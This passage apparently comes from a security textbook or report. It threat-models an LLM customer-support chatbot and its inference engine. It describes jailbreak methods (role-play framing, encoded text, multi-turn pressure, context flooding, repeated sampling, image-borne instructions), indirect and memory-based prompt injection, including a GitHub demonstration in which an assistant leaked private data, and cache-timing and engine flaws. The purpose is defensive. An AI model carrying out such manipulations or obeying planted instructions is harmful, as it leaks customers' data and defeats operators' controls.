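In case B, the threat enters as tampering, through the flow from the review store to the server, and the harm happens later as information disclosure in a reply. An analyst who looked at each element separately could record two minor problems and miss the case that joins them. The reviewer plants the text, but the reply goes to whoever is using the chat when the server retrieves that review, probably an innocent customer. If that customer sees a stranger's address, the stranger has been harmed and the abuse case is complete,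 although the reviewer has gained nothing except mischief. If the reviewer wants the data, the path has a gap that is easy to overlook, and the team has to say how the data gets from the reply to the reviewer. These are separate cases with different actors, and the shop may care more about one than the other.

Case B works only if the order lookup can return an order that does not belong to the logged-in customer. If it cannot, a planted review cannot make the model disclose a stranger's order in that customer's chat, because the model never receives it. This condition is worth recording on its own line, of the kind Sindre and Opdahl's template provides.

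STRIDE is not much help with case C. Nobody has impersonated the shop, since the message came from its own chatbot. No record has changed or leaked, and the service is running normally. An analyst could call it tampering with the model's behaviour, but it is hard to imagine finding the case by looking for tampering. The analyst would find it faster from the asset list, which includes the shop's reputation, or by inserting "not" into a description of normal use, such as "the chatbot answers customers politely".

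The team still has to describe how case C leads to harm. In this design the chatbot can reply only in the chat window, so an abusive message harms nobody until the visitor publishes it or shows it to its target. If the shop later lets the chatbot send e-mail, the message could go straight to a victim, and the team would need to rewrite the case with a shorter path to a worse harm.

### Which threats the published methods miss

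In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried three published threat-modelling methods on a small company's real product. The product reads customers' e-mails and attachments and writes market reports, partly using language models. All three methods start from a data-flow diagram and add threats specific to AI. The researchers compared the methods' output with the ten categories in OWASP's list for language-model applications, nine of which were relevant.

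Two of the three methods covered four of the nine categories, and the other covered three. All three found threats of disclosure, data poisoning and excessive resource use. One of them, a framework modelled on STRIDE, missed prompt injection, so it might well have missed case B. None found threats of excessive agency, which is OWASP's term for giving a model more functions, permissions or freedom than it needs. Case A is largely a problem of that kind. The methods also found no threats involving system prompt leakage, supply-chain weaknesses or unsafe output handling.

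This is one system whose models mostly wrote reports, so there may have been less agency to find than in a chatbot that pays refunds. The researchers also matched threats to categories conservatively. Counting categories is an imperfect measure too, because a method could score on all nine by listing them, which would produce the orphan misuse cases that Dashti and Radomirović warn about. Even so, the pattern of blanks is a reason to go through the chatbot's tools by hand, one at a time.

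Seven of the company's developers read the results and rated the methods. None of them had applied the methods, so their ratings for effort are guesses. They considered prompt injection, data poisoning and leaks the most valuable findings, and one wrote of leaks through cloud services that "we wouldn't have caught that on our own". They rated the methods lowest on coverage of threats that involve people as well as software. They wanted templates, a short training session and a connection to their existing ticketing system.

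### ThreMoLIA

Drawing and questioning a diagram takes time and security experience. In *ThreMoLIA*, Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) proposed handing part of the work to a language model. Their design collects a product's diagrams, specifications and earlier threat models in a database. When someone requests a threat model, the program retrieves the relevant documents and gives them to a language model with lists of known threats. It then checks the result for format and consistency and gives it a health score. They planned to repeat the process whenever the product changed, so adding e-mail to the kettle shop's chatbot would trigger a new analysis.

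In 2025, using a chatbot to identify threats from a system's design was still mostly a plan. In the only trial, ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo received a description of one simple application and replied by asking whether to analyse the whole system or a single component, and which list of threats to use. Jedrzejewski and colleagues found this encouraging, but the reply doesn't show how well the chatbot identifies threats.

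*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) provided better evidence a year later. It tested a working version of ThreMoLIA, using GPT-5, on two applications deliberately built with flaws. One is an imitation bank with 63 known flaws, ten of them in its AI customer support. ThreMoLIA and Microsoft's threat-modelling tool received the system's diagrams and descriptions, but not the list of flaws. An expert then counted how many of the flaws matched at least one threat in the output.

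Microsoft's tool covered 35 of the bank's 63 flaws, but none of the ten in its AI support. ThreMoLIA covered 46 from the diagram alone, 54 with some further documentation, and 52 with more still. Merging the last two results gave 58, or 92%, including all ten AI flaws. If the merged figure is a simple union, six flaws turned up only in the run with less documentation and four only in the run with more. A team using such a tool should probably run it more than once.

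Unlike Karagjaur's percentage, this one measures missed flaws, at least among those the application's makers put there. It ignores false alarms. Adamov and colleagues rightly argue that a threat with no matching flaw may still be valid, but ignoring false alarms means that a tool could score 100% by producing an enormous list that somebody would have to read. The researchers also built ThreMoLIA themselves. They renamed both applications in case GPT-5's training data included them.

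### Abuse stories written by language models

ThreMoLIA produces threats, which a person then has to turn into abuse cases. Some researchers have had language models write the cases directly. In *Generating Abuse Stories and Misuse Cases using Large Language Models*, Cheh, Shing and colleagues (2024) had five models work from two kinds of ordinary design document, writing misuse cases from use-case scenarios and abuse stories from user stories. A user story is a one-sentence description of what a user wants and why, and an abuse story is its hostile equivalent. The instructions set strict requirements for the output.

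The models produced a large number of both, covering a diverse set of attacks, and Cheh and colleagues think these complement what developers come up with on their own. They also report that getting meaningful results required "extensive postprocessing". Their abstract does not give the share of usable results or the hours of editing, so a team cannot tell from it whether the method would save time. They conclude that the models offer people without security training a way to get started.

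In *Using LLMs to Elicit Security Requirements for Service-Oriented Cyber Ranges*, Takaronis, Kollarou and colleagues (2026) had language models write security requirements for a training environment where people practise cyber defence. The models wrote 84 requirements, which the researchers consolidated into 27. Only 44.4% met the standard for testability, which would be 12 of the 27. Requirements are not abuse cases, but a team that asked several models for abuse cases could expect a similar amount of overlap.

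Models have improved quickly since 2024, so a team would probably have less editing to do now than Cheh and colleagues did. However, some of the faults are easy to miss in a quick read. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested models on STRIDE classification. Some answers cited references that do not exist, and others gave a STRIDE type and then contradicted it in the explanation. The study recommends against letting the models it tested do threat modelling on their own, even where their average accuracy is reasonable.

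Generating cases does not require a language model. Cheh, Tay and Chen had earlier produced misuse cases automatically from use-case scenarios and design constraints supplied by the user. The scenarios already had test code, so the misuse cases could run as tests immediately. They exposed seven flaws, some of them new, in two widely used open-source applications. This kind of method can only vary what the scenarios already contain, but its output needs much less interpretation than a language model's.

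The diagram also helps check generated cases. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to write attack trees for software. Automatic checks reject any tree that refers to a component the software does not have, and a human expert then looks for false alarms among the rest. At the kettle shop, such a check would reject an abuse case about a loyalty scheme that the shop never built. It would let through a case in which the order lookup changes a delivery address, because the order lookup is on the diagram. Only someone who knows the shop's code could point out that the lookup cannot change anything.

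## Jailbreaks and manipulations the cases must cover

A data-flow diagram shows where text enters a feature, but not what people might write there. To fill that gap, a team can check its abuse cases against the lists of known jailbreak and manipulation classes that researchers and security groups have published. A class such as role-play is a method an attacker might use in an abuse case, and several classes may lead to the same harm, such as a stolen refund. Each class exploits a different weakness, and that weakness determines what the requirement must cover.

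### False framing and disguised text

In false framing, someone gives the model an untrue account of who is asking or why. The familiar version is role-play, in which the user asks for a reply as part of a story. Training gives a model several aims, such as following instructions and declining harmful requests, and the framing makes them conflict. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this weakness "competing objectives" in the 2025 edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

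In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) match 14 categories of threat with signs that an operator could watch for. They point out that a request reframed as fiction may contain none of the words a filter blocks. One sign is a message that looks harmless but is close in meaning to known harmful requests.

Anyone who can type can use false framing. A visitor to the kettle shop might get the chatbot to produce the abuse in case C by having it speak as a fictional character, and a customer in case A might claim to be a manager. These need different requirements. The server records who has logged in, so the shop can require that nothing a customer types changes that customer's role. No such record shows whether a reply is insulting, so the requirement for case C has to define the forbidden reply, whatever story surrounds it, and still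 let a customer quote an abusive message to complain about it.

Disguised text changes a request's form but not its purpose. Odd spellings, invisible characters, encodings or another language can get a request past a filter that looks for known words, while the model still understands it. NIST calls the model's side of this weakness "mismatched generalization", meaning that general training covered more kinds of text than safety training did. The attacker needs little skill if someone else has written a tool to disguise the text.

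Zhang and colleagues suggest counting invisible characters, comparing the raw text with a standardised version, and looking for messages that break into unusually many tokens for their length. The token check could also flag honest customers, because tokenisers split text in some languages into many more tokens than English. The requirement should therefore list the languages the shop supports and limit wrongful refusals in each. It should also ensure that the filter checks the same text the model receives.

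A supplier's test results may not fully cover languages other than English or manipulation over several turns. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, present a jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. They built its text portion on a safety benchmark that uses single exchanges in English, and they acknowledge that this limits its coverage of both.

### Patience, length and repetition

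Gradual pressure gets past safeguards that judge one message at a time because no single message looks wrong. The model, however, computes each reply from the whole conversation, including its own earlier concessions. Zhang and colleagues classify this as "response manipulation". A customer who wants a refund outside policy needs only to keep asking, and may think of it as haggling. The requirement has to apply to the whole conversation and cover what happens when the customer opens a new one. For case A, it is simpler to have the refund function check the order against the returns policy and ignore the conversation.

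Very long inputs exploit the limits of what a model can attend to. Zhang and colleagues explain that a flood of text can displace the developer instructions from the model's effective attention. They call length an amplifier and not the root cause, since the model must still take outside text for an instruction. Anyone who can paste a long message can try this, and so can anyone whose long document the server retrieves. A limit on the chat box alone would miss the second route. The requirement needs a limit on the total, including retrieved documents and tool results, and a rule for what the server drops when the total is too long. A server that always drops the oldest text might drop the shop's own instructions. (Long inputs also cost money to process, which is a different kind of abuse.)

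Repeated attempts work because inference engines usually choose among the likely tokens partly at random, so the same message can get different replies. If a forbidden reply turns up once in a thousand tries, one customer will probably never see it, but somebody who sends the message 3,000 times has about a 95% chance of getting it, assuming the tries are independent. A requirement therefore has to state the number of attempts and define how the shop counts them. Counting by account works for case A, but the visitor in case C may not have logged in, and counting by network address can lump together everyone in the same office.

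### Images and audio

A customer may send a chatbot a photograph of a broken kettle. Pictures and recordings can carry instructions, which a filter that examines only typed text will miss. OWASP added these "cross-modal" attacks to its prompt injection entry in 2026. According to Respan, a software vendor that paraphrases the entry, the input need not be readable by a human or visible on the screen. Invicti describes such attacks as increasingly viable and mostly undefended.

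Any customer who can upload a file can attempt this attack, and so can the reviewer in case B if reviews may include pictures. Zhang and colleagues recommend extracting any words from the image, checking them for instruction-like language, and comparing them with the caption. The requirement should name every type of file the model accepts and apply the same rules to extracted words as to typed ones. A shop that has no use for audio can refuse it.

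A doctored photograph of a cracked kettle is a form of false framing, and it would pass all of those checks because it contains no instruction. If the chatbot may approve refunds based on a photograph, the requirement has to specify what other evidence the shop needs, such as the returned kettle.

### Instructions in other people's text

Indirect prompt injection can work even when the user is careful and honest and the attacker never opens the chat, because there is no boundary between instructions and data. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, quotes OWASP's new description of one form. An attacker plants text in a channel that needs few privileges but that the organisation trusts, such as a support ticket or an issue tracker. The user's model then acts with the user's credentials and takes "actions the attacker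 could not perform directly".

OWASP cites a 2025 case from the security company Invariant Labs involving GitHub, a service where programmers keep public and private projects. Anyone with an account can usually report an issue on a public project. The researchers put instructions in an issue on a project they had set up, then had an AI assistant review the open issues, a routine task. The assistant read the instructions, collected information from private projects on the same account, and published it where an outsider could see it.

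This was a demonstration, so nobody lost real secrets. The software connecting the assistant to GitHub worked as designed, and the assistant had permission to read both public and private projects. Limiting the assistant to one project at a time would have prevented the leak, even if nobody had recognised the planted text as an attack.

In case B, the reviewer who wants a stranger's address has no way to receive it because the kettle shop's chatbot can only reply in the chat, whereas the GitHub assistant in the demonstration could publish. If the shop later lets the chatbot post public answers on product pages, the reviewer will be able to read the data there, and the team should rewrite the case. For each source the model reads, a requirement against indirect injection has to record who can write to it and which records and tools the model can reach while text from that source is in its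 input.

### Persistent memory

Some chatbots save notes from one conversation for use in the next. An injected instruction that gets into those notes "doesn't expire after a single session", as Invicti puts it. The attack works because the server adds the saved text to later prompts without any record of how far to trust it. An attacker needs to write to the memory only once, through the chat or through a document the model reads.

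A note the chatbot saves may cause harm weeks later, and may harm a different customer if customers share a memory store. Zhang and colleagues list shared memory pools and the reuse of stale context among the causes of leaks between users, and both can cause leaks without an attacker. The requirement should cover what the chatbot may save, how long it may keep it, whose conversations it may reappear in, and how staff can find and delete it. Testers have to open a second conversation to check any of this.

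Operators need logs to trace the damage afterwards. OWASP's *Input threats*, a chapter of its AI security guide, recommends recording each action an AI agent takes, and the permission decision behind it, in "tamper-evident storage the agent cannot modify". With these records, the kettle shop could trace a bad refund to the conversation that led to it, and perhaps to the saved note.

### Hidden context and tools

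A model can repeat or paraphrase anything in its input, so any visitor can try to extract what the shop meant to hide. OWASP's 2025 list called this system prompt leakage. The 2026 list calls it hidden context exposure, which now also covers tool descriptions and policy text, according to an SC Media article produced with OWASP. OWASP treats exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks worse. For example, a customer in case A who has read the chatbot's exact refund rules knows which story to tell. Invicti rates the severity from informational to critical. Whether a leak is harmful in itself depends on what the context contains. The requirement should be that the hidden context contains no credentials or other customers' data, and that no permission depends on the context staying secret.

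The weakness in tools comes from the shop's own design. OWASP calls it excessive agency and ranked it third in 2026, up from sixth. A hostile customer can exploit it, and a confused model can cause the same damage without an attacker. A refund function that can also change the payee's bank details has excess functionality. An order lookup that can read every customer's orders has excess permission. Issuing large refunds without human approval is excess autonomy. For each tool, a requirement has to state which records it may read or change, on whose authority, and above what amount a person must approve the action.

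Larry Maccherone, founder of the firm Lumenize, disputes that agency is the problem. Quoted by the software security company ReversingLabs, he argues that an AI system with less agency is also less able to find and close its own security gaps. That may be true of a system that maintains software, but being able to look up other customers' orders seems unlikely to make a support chatbot more secure.

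### How four taxonomies divide the same attacks

OWASP's list ranks the risks to an application. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue from the US non-profit MITRE, breaks an attacker's operation into tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims, and techniques for achieving them. NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals and capabilities and by whether the attack comes during training or after deployment. MLCommons divides text jailbreaks into those made from templates, through encodings, or by optimisation, an automated search for input that works. For models that accept pictures, it divides jailbreaks by whether the attack is in the text, the image or both.

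The table places the three kettle-shop cases in each scheme, although some of the placements are open to argument.

| | A: Refund outside policy | B: Another customer's order | C: Abusive messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP 2026 | Prompt injection; excessive agency | Prompt injection; excessive agency; sensitive information disclosure | Prompt injection |
| MITRE ATLAS | Direct prompt injection, leading to financial harm | Indirect prompt injection, leading to a data leak | Jailbreak, leading to harm to reputation |
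| NIST | Direct prompting attack on the system's integrity | Indirect prompt injection that compromises privacy | Direct prompting attack that enables misuse |
| MLCommons | Outside its list of hazards | Outside its definition of a jailbreak | Jailbreak, if the abuse matches a hazard such as hate |

Case B falls into three OWASP classes because the list mixes causes and effects. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese developers' site, describes a diagram in the 2026 document that partly separates the two. The diagram has an outer ring of ways in, a middle ring of amplifiers and a centre of impacts. Excessive agency and hidden context exposure are amplifiers, but their dashed outlines show that they can belong to more than one ring. An attack moves inwards. Defenders are supposed to start at the centre, with the impact they can least tolerate, and work outwards.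 A team that starts each abuse case from a harm already follows this advice.

Eric also reviewed OWASP's recommended defences and found that six of the ten entries rely on the same few measures: giving the model the least privilege it needs, checking permissions on the server, and checking output before anything uses it. Of the other four, supply-chain attacks and poisoned data require checks on where models and data came from, unbounded consumption requires spending limits, and misinformation requires verification.

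MLCommons uses the narrowest definition of a jailbreak. Goel and colleagues follow a forthcoming international standard in treating a jailbreak as prompt injection by the user. The planted review in case B is therefore not a jailbreak under this definition, even if it defeats a safeguard. Case A involves the right kind of input, but an undeserved refund isn't among the hazards they test, which include violent crimes, hate and privacy harms. A model could therefore do very well on their benchmark and still grant the refund.

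Zhang and colleagues categorise these attacks differently. They put fictional reframing under adversarial inputs, gradual drift under response manipulation, and repeated attempts to get around a refusal under misuse, so a team that looked only under their "prompt injection" heading would miss all three. The number of labels also grows as systems become more capable. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that OWASP maps injection to six of the ten categories on its separate list for AI agents.

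It makes sense to write one abuse case for each harm and path, and record the labels beside it. If the team files case B separately under all three OWASP classes, three people may each fix part of it, or each may assume that someone else has.

### How OWASP ranked its 2026 list

OWASP's earlier lists were based only on practitioners' judgement. For 2026 the project added 7,714 incidents from vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that 6,639 of them, or 86%, had enough detail for classifiers to sort. The project leaders gave the incidents a quarter of the weight in the ranking so that one noisy year could not overturn the practitioners' judgement.

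Prompt injection came first in the vote and twelfth in the incidents, according to RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026). RockCyber is the firm of Rock Lambros, whom Cyber Security News names as one of the project's two leads. A simple weighted average of the two ranks would have given

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75

An entry ranked second on both measures would have scored 2 and finished ahead. Invicti writes that the vote and the data fully agree on sensitive information disclosure, which finished second. If both ranked it second, OWASP must have combined something other than the ranks, perhaps the underlying scores.

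RockCyber also reports how far the vote and the incidents agreed overall, using Cohen's kappa. This statistic compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The result was 0.20, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with anything from no real agreement to a moderate amount. RockCyber puts the number of voters at roughly 29, which would mean that three-quarters of the ranking came from about 29 people. Invicti refers to the judgement of hundreds of practitioners, but that may include everyone who contributed to the document.

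OWASP attributes prompt injection's low count to teams' efforts against it. This "defense effect" is plausible, but the rest of the list casts some doubt on it. Companies have also worked hard for decades to stop data leaks, yet disclosure still ranks high in the incidents. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in June OWASP's Ariel Fogel called injection an "unresolved problem". If Wilson and Fogel are right, the defences holding the count down must be mostly outside the model.

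Another explanation, from RockCyber, is that the databases count a different kind of problem. A typical entry records a flaw in a particular version of a product, but an injection often has no faulty version and no patch, and the vendor may not agree that anything is broken. The GitHub demonstration fits this description well. Classification could also matter, because if the classifiers gave each incident a single label, an injection that ended in a data leak might have counted only as disclosure.

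Researchers' searches for prompt injections also suggest an undercount. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes how one independent researcher, Johann Rehberger, published a report a day in August 2025 on AI tools vulnerable to prompt injection. By the middle of the month, the tools included ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The reports covered demonstrated weaknesses rather than attacks on victims, so they do not show how often criminals exploit them. But many of the weaknesses were in products from well-funded companies that knew about the problem.

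Gaps in the databases are probably the larger part of the explanation. Measuring the effect of defences would require comparing attempted and successful injections at companies with strong and weak defences, but public vulnerability databases do not record failed attempts.

Misinformation had the opposite result, ranking near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incidents. OWASP moved it up from ninth to seventh. It is worth a case at the kettle shop too, because a chatbot that confidently misstates the returns policy can cost a customer money even when there is no attacker. The team can write it as one of Sindre and Opdahl's accidental misuses.

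RockCyber advises spending first where the vote and the incidents agree, then weighing both against a company's own exposure. In OWASP's September announcement (2026), Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, says the vote and the incidents agree most clearly on excessive agency. For the kettle shop, that means securing the refund function and the order lookup before improving the chat box filter.

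## Abuse of the inference engine

A shop can secure its chatbot's refund function and order lookup but still lose money or data through the inference engine. Some companies run the engine themselves, using software such as the open-source vLLM and SGLang or Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. Others rent a model from a supplier that runs the engine. The operator is whoever runs the engine, which may not be the company that develops the chatbot.

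Suppose the kettle shop runs a downloaded model on vLLM. The shop's server sends the engine a request containing the conversation and some settings. The engine checks the server's key, fits the conversation into a template, groups the request with others, reuses any stored computation, picks tokens according to the settings and returns the output. Each stage has its own abuses, and most of them don't involve a jailbreak.

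### Authentication

The engine should accept requests only from senders with a secret key. In 2026 an audit by the security firm X41 found a way to use vLLM without one. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48746*, a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.1 out of 10 and lists every version from 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0 as affected. An intruder can use computing power at the shop's expense and send messages that bypass any filters on the shop's own server.

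According to vLLM's *Security* guide, even a working key protects only some of the addresses at which the engine accepts requests. Requests to the others can run the model, pause it or change its weights without a key. The guide recommends a reverse proxy, a server in front of the engine that passes on only requests to approved addresses. The requirement should be that only the shop's server can reach the engine, and only at those addresses, even when the key check fails.

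### The prompt template

During training, a chat model learns to expect special markers around the developer instructions and each turn of the conversation, which a chat template adds. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2012* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, reports that vLLM used optional template settings before checking them properly, so the sender of a request could block the server for long periods.

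GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package*, a list of known vLLM flaws, includes one in which the engine treated markers typed in a user's text as genuine and could crash. This is the familiar confusion of instructions and data, but ordinary software can prevent it here because the engine adds the genuine markers itself and can encode anything a user types as plain text. The requirement should include this encoding and should stop customers from choosing the template or its settings.

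### Batching

Engines process many customers' requests together to make better use of the hardware. GitLab lists an arithmetic error in vLLM that could give the last request in a batch some or all of the first user's result. At the kettle shop, this could show a stranger another customer's order, as in case B, but without a planted review or even an attacker. Restricting the order lookup would not help, because the lookup would have worked correctly for the first customer.

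Another flaw on the list could expose leftover graphics memory that might hold other users' data. Several others let one malformed request stop the engine for everyone.

Each reply must contain only results from the customer's own request. Testers can send many requests at once, each with a different harmless code word, and look for code words in the wrong replies. Finding none is weak evidence that the engine is safe, because the leak happens only under certain conditions, so the operator also needs to install fixes promptly. A company with very sensitive data may want an engine to itself.

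### The 2025 audit of shared caches

As a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate results, called keys and values, for each token. In a chat model these depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts with the same opening produce the same results for that part. Engines save time by caching these results and reusing them, but a fast response can reveal that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

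Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers for this in September and October 2024. They used one account as the victim and another as the attacker. The victim sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and the attacker then sent one that matched the first 95% of it. The researchers measured the time until the first token of the reply. For comparison, they timed new random prompts that could not be in the cache. They collected 250 timings of each kind and compared them using

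*D* = maximum over *t* of [*F*ₕᵢₜ(*t*) − *F*ₘᵢₛₛ(*t*)]

where *F*(*t*) is the share of responses that had started by time *t*. A large *D* means that the matching prompts tended to be faster. They reported caching only if a difference that large had less than a one in 100 million chance of arising without it, with a stricter threshold where they ran several tests.

The researchers repeated the test with both accounts belonging to the same user, then to two users in one organisation, then to users in different organisations. They found caching at eight providers. Seven of these, including OpenAI and Microsoft Azure, shared at least one model's cache across all customers. After the researchers reported the problem, at least five providers made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations or updating their documentation.

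The attack lets an attacker check a guess about what somebody sent, but Gu and colleagues could not use it to extract an unknown prompt token by token. They could not reliably detect one extra matching token, and each guess put the attacker's own text in the cache, which spoiled later measurements. Detection also became less reliable as prompts fell below about 1,000 tokens. OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) gives the equivalent leak in vLLM a severity of only 2.6.

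That seems about right for short complaints about kettles. But if a chatbot reviews contracts, somebody with a copy of a draft merger agreement might learn that another customer had uploaded the same draft, which could be valuable to a share trader.

### Isolating customers who share an account

Providers that isolate their caches usually do so by organisation, but this does not separate customers who reach the model through one company's account. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, showed this with OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards its users' requests to many model providers. Fahey tested one model at each of three providers in late 2025. All three shared their caches between users of OpenRouter's default service, though none shared its cache between accounts when Fahey contacted it directly. The rate of cache hits between users was 100% at Groq and 4.8% at OpenAI, while the evidence for Fireworks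 came from timings. The sharing stopped when users supplied their own provider keys.

Fahey calls this a "shared responsibility gap". The providers treat each account as one trusted group, but the gateway puts strangers into the same account. A chatbot company that rents a model also puts its customers, who are strangers to each other, into one account.

vLLM offers a remedy, a value called a salt that the developer can attach to each request. As vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains, the engine divides a prompt into blocks and labels each with a hash, a short code computed from the block and everything before it. The salt goes into the first block's hash and so affects every later one. Two requests can share stored results only if their salts match. Weights & Biases' *Prefix caching* describes a similar control for developers who use that company's hosted models.

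If each customer has a different salt, the engine has to process a chatbot's developer instructions again for each customer, even though the instructions are the same. Gu and colleagues expect separate caches to keep much of the speed advantage because different users rarely send prompts with long matching openings, but customers of one chatbot all send those same instructions. The contract service should probably use separate salts anyway, though the kettle shop may not need them.

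The requirement should cover whole conversations, including tool use. A test that sent single messages would have missed a flaw GitLab lists, in which vLLM, when running OpenAI's gpt-oss models, dropped the salt after a tool call and put the rest of the conversation in the common cache.

### Decoding settings and output

Decoding settings control how the engine chooses tokens and how much it produces. One of them sets the number of alternative replies to generate for a prompt. Older versions of vLLM had no upper limit, so one request could exhaust the server's memory. The default limit is now 16,384, and the vLLM project suggests 64 or 128 for public services. The kettle shop needs one reply at a time, so its server should set the number to one and ignore any value the customer sends.

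Another flaw on GitLab's list let a common setting crash the engine when the operator had turned on a particular method of speeding up generation. The method was not unusual either, so testers should try the allowed settings with the same engine options as the live service.

The output stage can reveal more than the reply. Some engines also return the probabilities of candidate tokens, which can help someone copy the model. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* recommends limiting access to these probabilities. GitLab lists error messages that revealed file paths, usernames and memory addresses. The shop's server should pass on only the reply and replace technical errors with a general message.

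### Limits on computing and spending

OWASP uses "unbounded consumption" for a system that lets users run a model excessively and without control. This may slow the service or make it unavailable, run up a large bill, or allow someone to copy the model. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the risk rose from tenth to sixth in OWASP's 2026 list. The actor does not have to be hostile. A thousand visitors like the one who asked the Watsonville chatbot for Python code could run up a noticeable bill.

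A limit on messages alone does not control the cost, because messages vary in length and the model may run several times to answer one of them. If a company rents its model by the token, its maximum daily bill is

*M* × *R* × (*I* × *p*ᵢₙ + *O* × *p*ₒᵤₜ)

where *M* is the number of messages allowed per day, *R* the number of model runs per message, *I* and *O* the maximum input and output tokens per run, and *p*ᵢₙ and *p*ₒᵤₜ their prices. Suppose input costs $1 per million tokens and output $5. With limits of 8,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, each run costs at most $0.0105. Four runs per message and 10,000 messages a day give a maximum of $420. Without a limit on runs, a chatbot stuck in a loop of tool calls could exceed this without any help from an attacker.

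Limits per customer also slow down attackers who need many attempts. OWASP gives the example of an attack that takes 10,000 interactions, which would last about a week at one per minute. An attacker with 100 accounts could finish in under two hours, so OWASP recommends a limit on total use as well. But a total limit creates another abuse case, because someone can use up the day's allowance on purpose and leave honest customers without a chatbot. The shop could reserve part of the allowance for customers with recent orders and offer a contact form when the rest runs out.

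A documented limit may not apply to every route by which a file can arrive, so each limit needs a test on every route. vLLM limits decoded audio to 600 seconds by default because a small compressed file can expand enormously in memory. According to GitLab, the engine applied this limit to transcription requests but not to audio sent through chat. It also checked the size of uploaded recordings only after reading the whole file.

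### Flaws shared between engines

Some of the most serious flaws are ordinary software bugs that don't involve language. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes one that the company first found in Meta's Llama Stack. The software accepted data over a network connection without checking who sent it, then loaded the data using Python's pickle format, which can run code as it loads. An attacker who could reach the connection could therefore run programs on the server. Meta switched to a safer format, but Oligo then found nearly identical code in TensorRT-LLM, vLLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the flaw spread because projects reused each other's code.

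Isolating the internal connections would have stopped attackers outside the network, whereas changing engines might not have helped. The vLLM guide tells operators to isolate these connections because communication between machines running vLLM is insecure by default. Operators can require this isolation before anyone discovers a particular flaw, and the requirement still applies after the flaw is fixed.

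Operators also need to know which features they use. GitLab rates another vLLM flaw 9.8 because it let outsiders run code on the server, but it affected only engines serving a model that accepts video. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw, but according to a later entry, part of the fix was incomplete, and newer routes could still reveal the memory addresses that had made the attack easier. Several entries in the list describe flaws that developers fixed in one place and missed in another, so an operator who closes a case after installing one update may have to reopen it.

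### What the operator and the developer control

The kettle shop controls both the inference engine and the chatbot. If it rented the model, the engine's controls would belong to another company.

| Stage | Engine operator | Chatbot developer |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Which addresses accept requests, and from whom | Who can use the chatbot, and where the server keeps its key |
| Prompt template | The template and the checks on its settings | Which text goes under which role |
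| Batching | The engine version and who shares the hardware | Whether to pay for a separate engine, if the operator offers one |
| Shared cache | Whether isolation is available and works | Which customers share a salt or account |
| Decoding settings | The maximum values | The values in each request |
| Output | Error messages and access to probabilities | What the customer sees |

Many requirements need action from both the developer and the operator. A salt, for example, works only if the developer sends it and the operator's engine uses it. OWASP says that when a provider cannot practically limit the rate of requests but the deployer can, the provider must clearly delegate and document that responsibility. The same approach makes sense for the other shared controls. A developer who rents the model can put the operator's part in the contract, but may have no way to check that the operator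 does it.

### Tying a requirement to a configuration

The result of a jailbreak test applies to a particular model version, template and set of decoding settings. A new model version may compute different probabilities from the same tokens. A new template changes the tokens themselves and may remove markers that the model learned to associate with the developer's instructions. Decoding settings change how often the engine picks an unlikely token.

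The engine's temperature setting, *T*, raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/*T*. Suppose a reply can begin with only two tokens, and the model favours the one that starts a refusal over the one that starts a forbidden answer by 99 to 1. At a temperature of 1, the engine picks the forbidden start once in 100 tries. At 2, the odds fall to about 10 to 1, and the engine picks the forbidden start about once in 11 tries. Testing the same model at the lower temperature would therefore give a poor estimate of the risk at the higher one.

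The requirement should therefore name the model version, template, decoding settings, engine version, developer instructions and filters. A change to any of these should trigger a new test. The engine version matters even when the model stays the same. vLLM used to ignore the rotation information stored with some photographs, so the model could receive an image at a different angle from the one a person would see. Correcting this changes the model's input and could change how the model responds to instructions in a picture.

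OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard, a catalogue of 191 testable requirements, has chapters on model change control and deployment configuration. OWASP's guide to input threats recommends logging the model version and settings with each output. With these logs, the operator can tell whether a reported jailbreak happened under the configuration it tested.

Naming a version does not guarantee that the engine loads it. GitLab describes a flaw in which vLLM could load some of a model's code, weights or image-processing files from another version, even when operators had specified a fixed one. The operator should check which files the engine loaded. With a rented model, the developer should choose a fixed version if the supplier offers one. If the supplier can update the model without notice, the developer has to repeat the tests on a schedule.

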